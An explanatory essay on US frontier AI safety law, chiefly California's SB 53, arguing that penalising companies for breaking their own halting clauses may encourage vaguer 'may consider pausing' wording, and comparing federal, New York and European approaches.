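California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI and xAI both chose higher casualty figures for themselves. But the law lets each company set its own thresholds and decide what to do when a model reaches them.

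In California, a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The same maximum applies to a company that fails to publish a framework or report an incident. The state's attorney general can seek these penalties, and employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

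SB 53 therefore makes some halting clauses enforceable for the first time. If a company states in its framework under this law that it "will pause" when its safeguards fail, and then doesn't, the attorney general can sue. The law doesn't impose a duty to pause on companies whose frameworks lack such a clause.

The penalty is small for the companies it applies to. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and limited the framework duty to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. For the smallest of these companies, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The publicity of a court case would probably hurt a company more than the penalty.

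California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in 2025, but amendments removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. Both states ended up with a duty to publish but no duty to stop. Illinois' SB 315 includes audits, which can test whether a company follows its framework but do not require it to stop.

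### The White House

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It asks companies to give the government access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month's access could help officials notice that a model had passed a threshold. But the framework for these reviews was still unpublished three months later, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. Without the framework, the public can't tell what happens if the reviewers think a model is too dangerous.

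On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All six companies had already made the halt pledge. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", which also describes the Seoul Commitments, but the accord's main advantage over them is the outside auditor.

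The American government can stop a model when it wants to, as its order on Claude Fable 5 showed in June 2026. This power can stop a company that wants to continue, but it doesn't make the company keep its promises.

### Why a vague clause is safer

A law that enforces a company's own commitments gives the company a reason to word them carefully. Suppose two large developers in California find the same dangerous capability in their models, and neither has an adequate safeguard. One has written in its framework that it "will stop training" in this situation, and the other that it "may consider pausing". Both continue training. The first has violated its framework and could face a penalty, while the second has not, so both would presumably choose the second wording in future.

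This result is perverse because the company that made the more responsible promise is the only one at legal risk. A firm promise exposes even companies that intend to stop to disputes over whether their safeguards were inadequate or whether they stopped soon enough.

Companies can also keep their ambitious promises out of the legally enforceable document. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are already separate from the companies' main safety policies. There are innocent reasons for this, since the laws have their own definitions and deadlines. But a strict commitment to halt in a voluntary policy may have no legal force if the company designates a different document as its framework under SB 53.

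This incentive probably doesn't explain much of the weakening of halting clauses so far. xAI's "may" and Google DeepMind's exemption for development both predate the signing of SB 53 on 29 September 2025, although the companies could have seen the law coming. Anthropic attributed its 2026 rewrite to competitors, unclear tests and slow governments, not to legal risk. A maximum penalty of $1 million gives a company little reason to rewrite a policy or to stop training a model worth billions. The incentive would grow if legislators raised the penalties without setting minimum standards for what a framework must contain.

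Defenders of this kind of law can reply that it limits vagueness in other ways. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the Seoul text, companies are also supposed to give reasons, but nobody can penalise one that doesn't. SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements, though the California State Assembly's analysis notes an exception for those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that replaced "will" with "may" would have to justify the change to customers, employees and journalists, and could be penalised if it made up the justification.

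Audits would also help. An auditor with access to a company's test results could discover that the company had reached a threshold and carried on, which the public could hardly learn from published documents. An early version of SB 53 required outside auditors to check companies against their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new profession time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The enacted law dropped that requirement.

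These measures work best on promises that are already clear. If a policy says only that a company "may consider" pausing, an auditor has to report that the company complied even if it considered pausing and decided against it. Publishing the reasons for a retreat makes it visible but doesn't prevent it, as Anthropic's openness about its rewrite showed.

The European code deals with vagueness more directly by setting some requirements for how a company words its framework. For the main kinds of systemic risk, a company must define "measurable" levels of capability and justify why its use of them keeps the risk acceptable. The AI Office can object to a framework that is too vague to apply, whereas California's attorney general would mostly have to take the company's halting clause as written.
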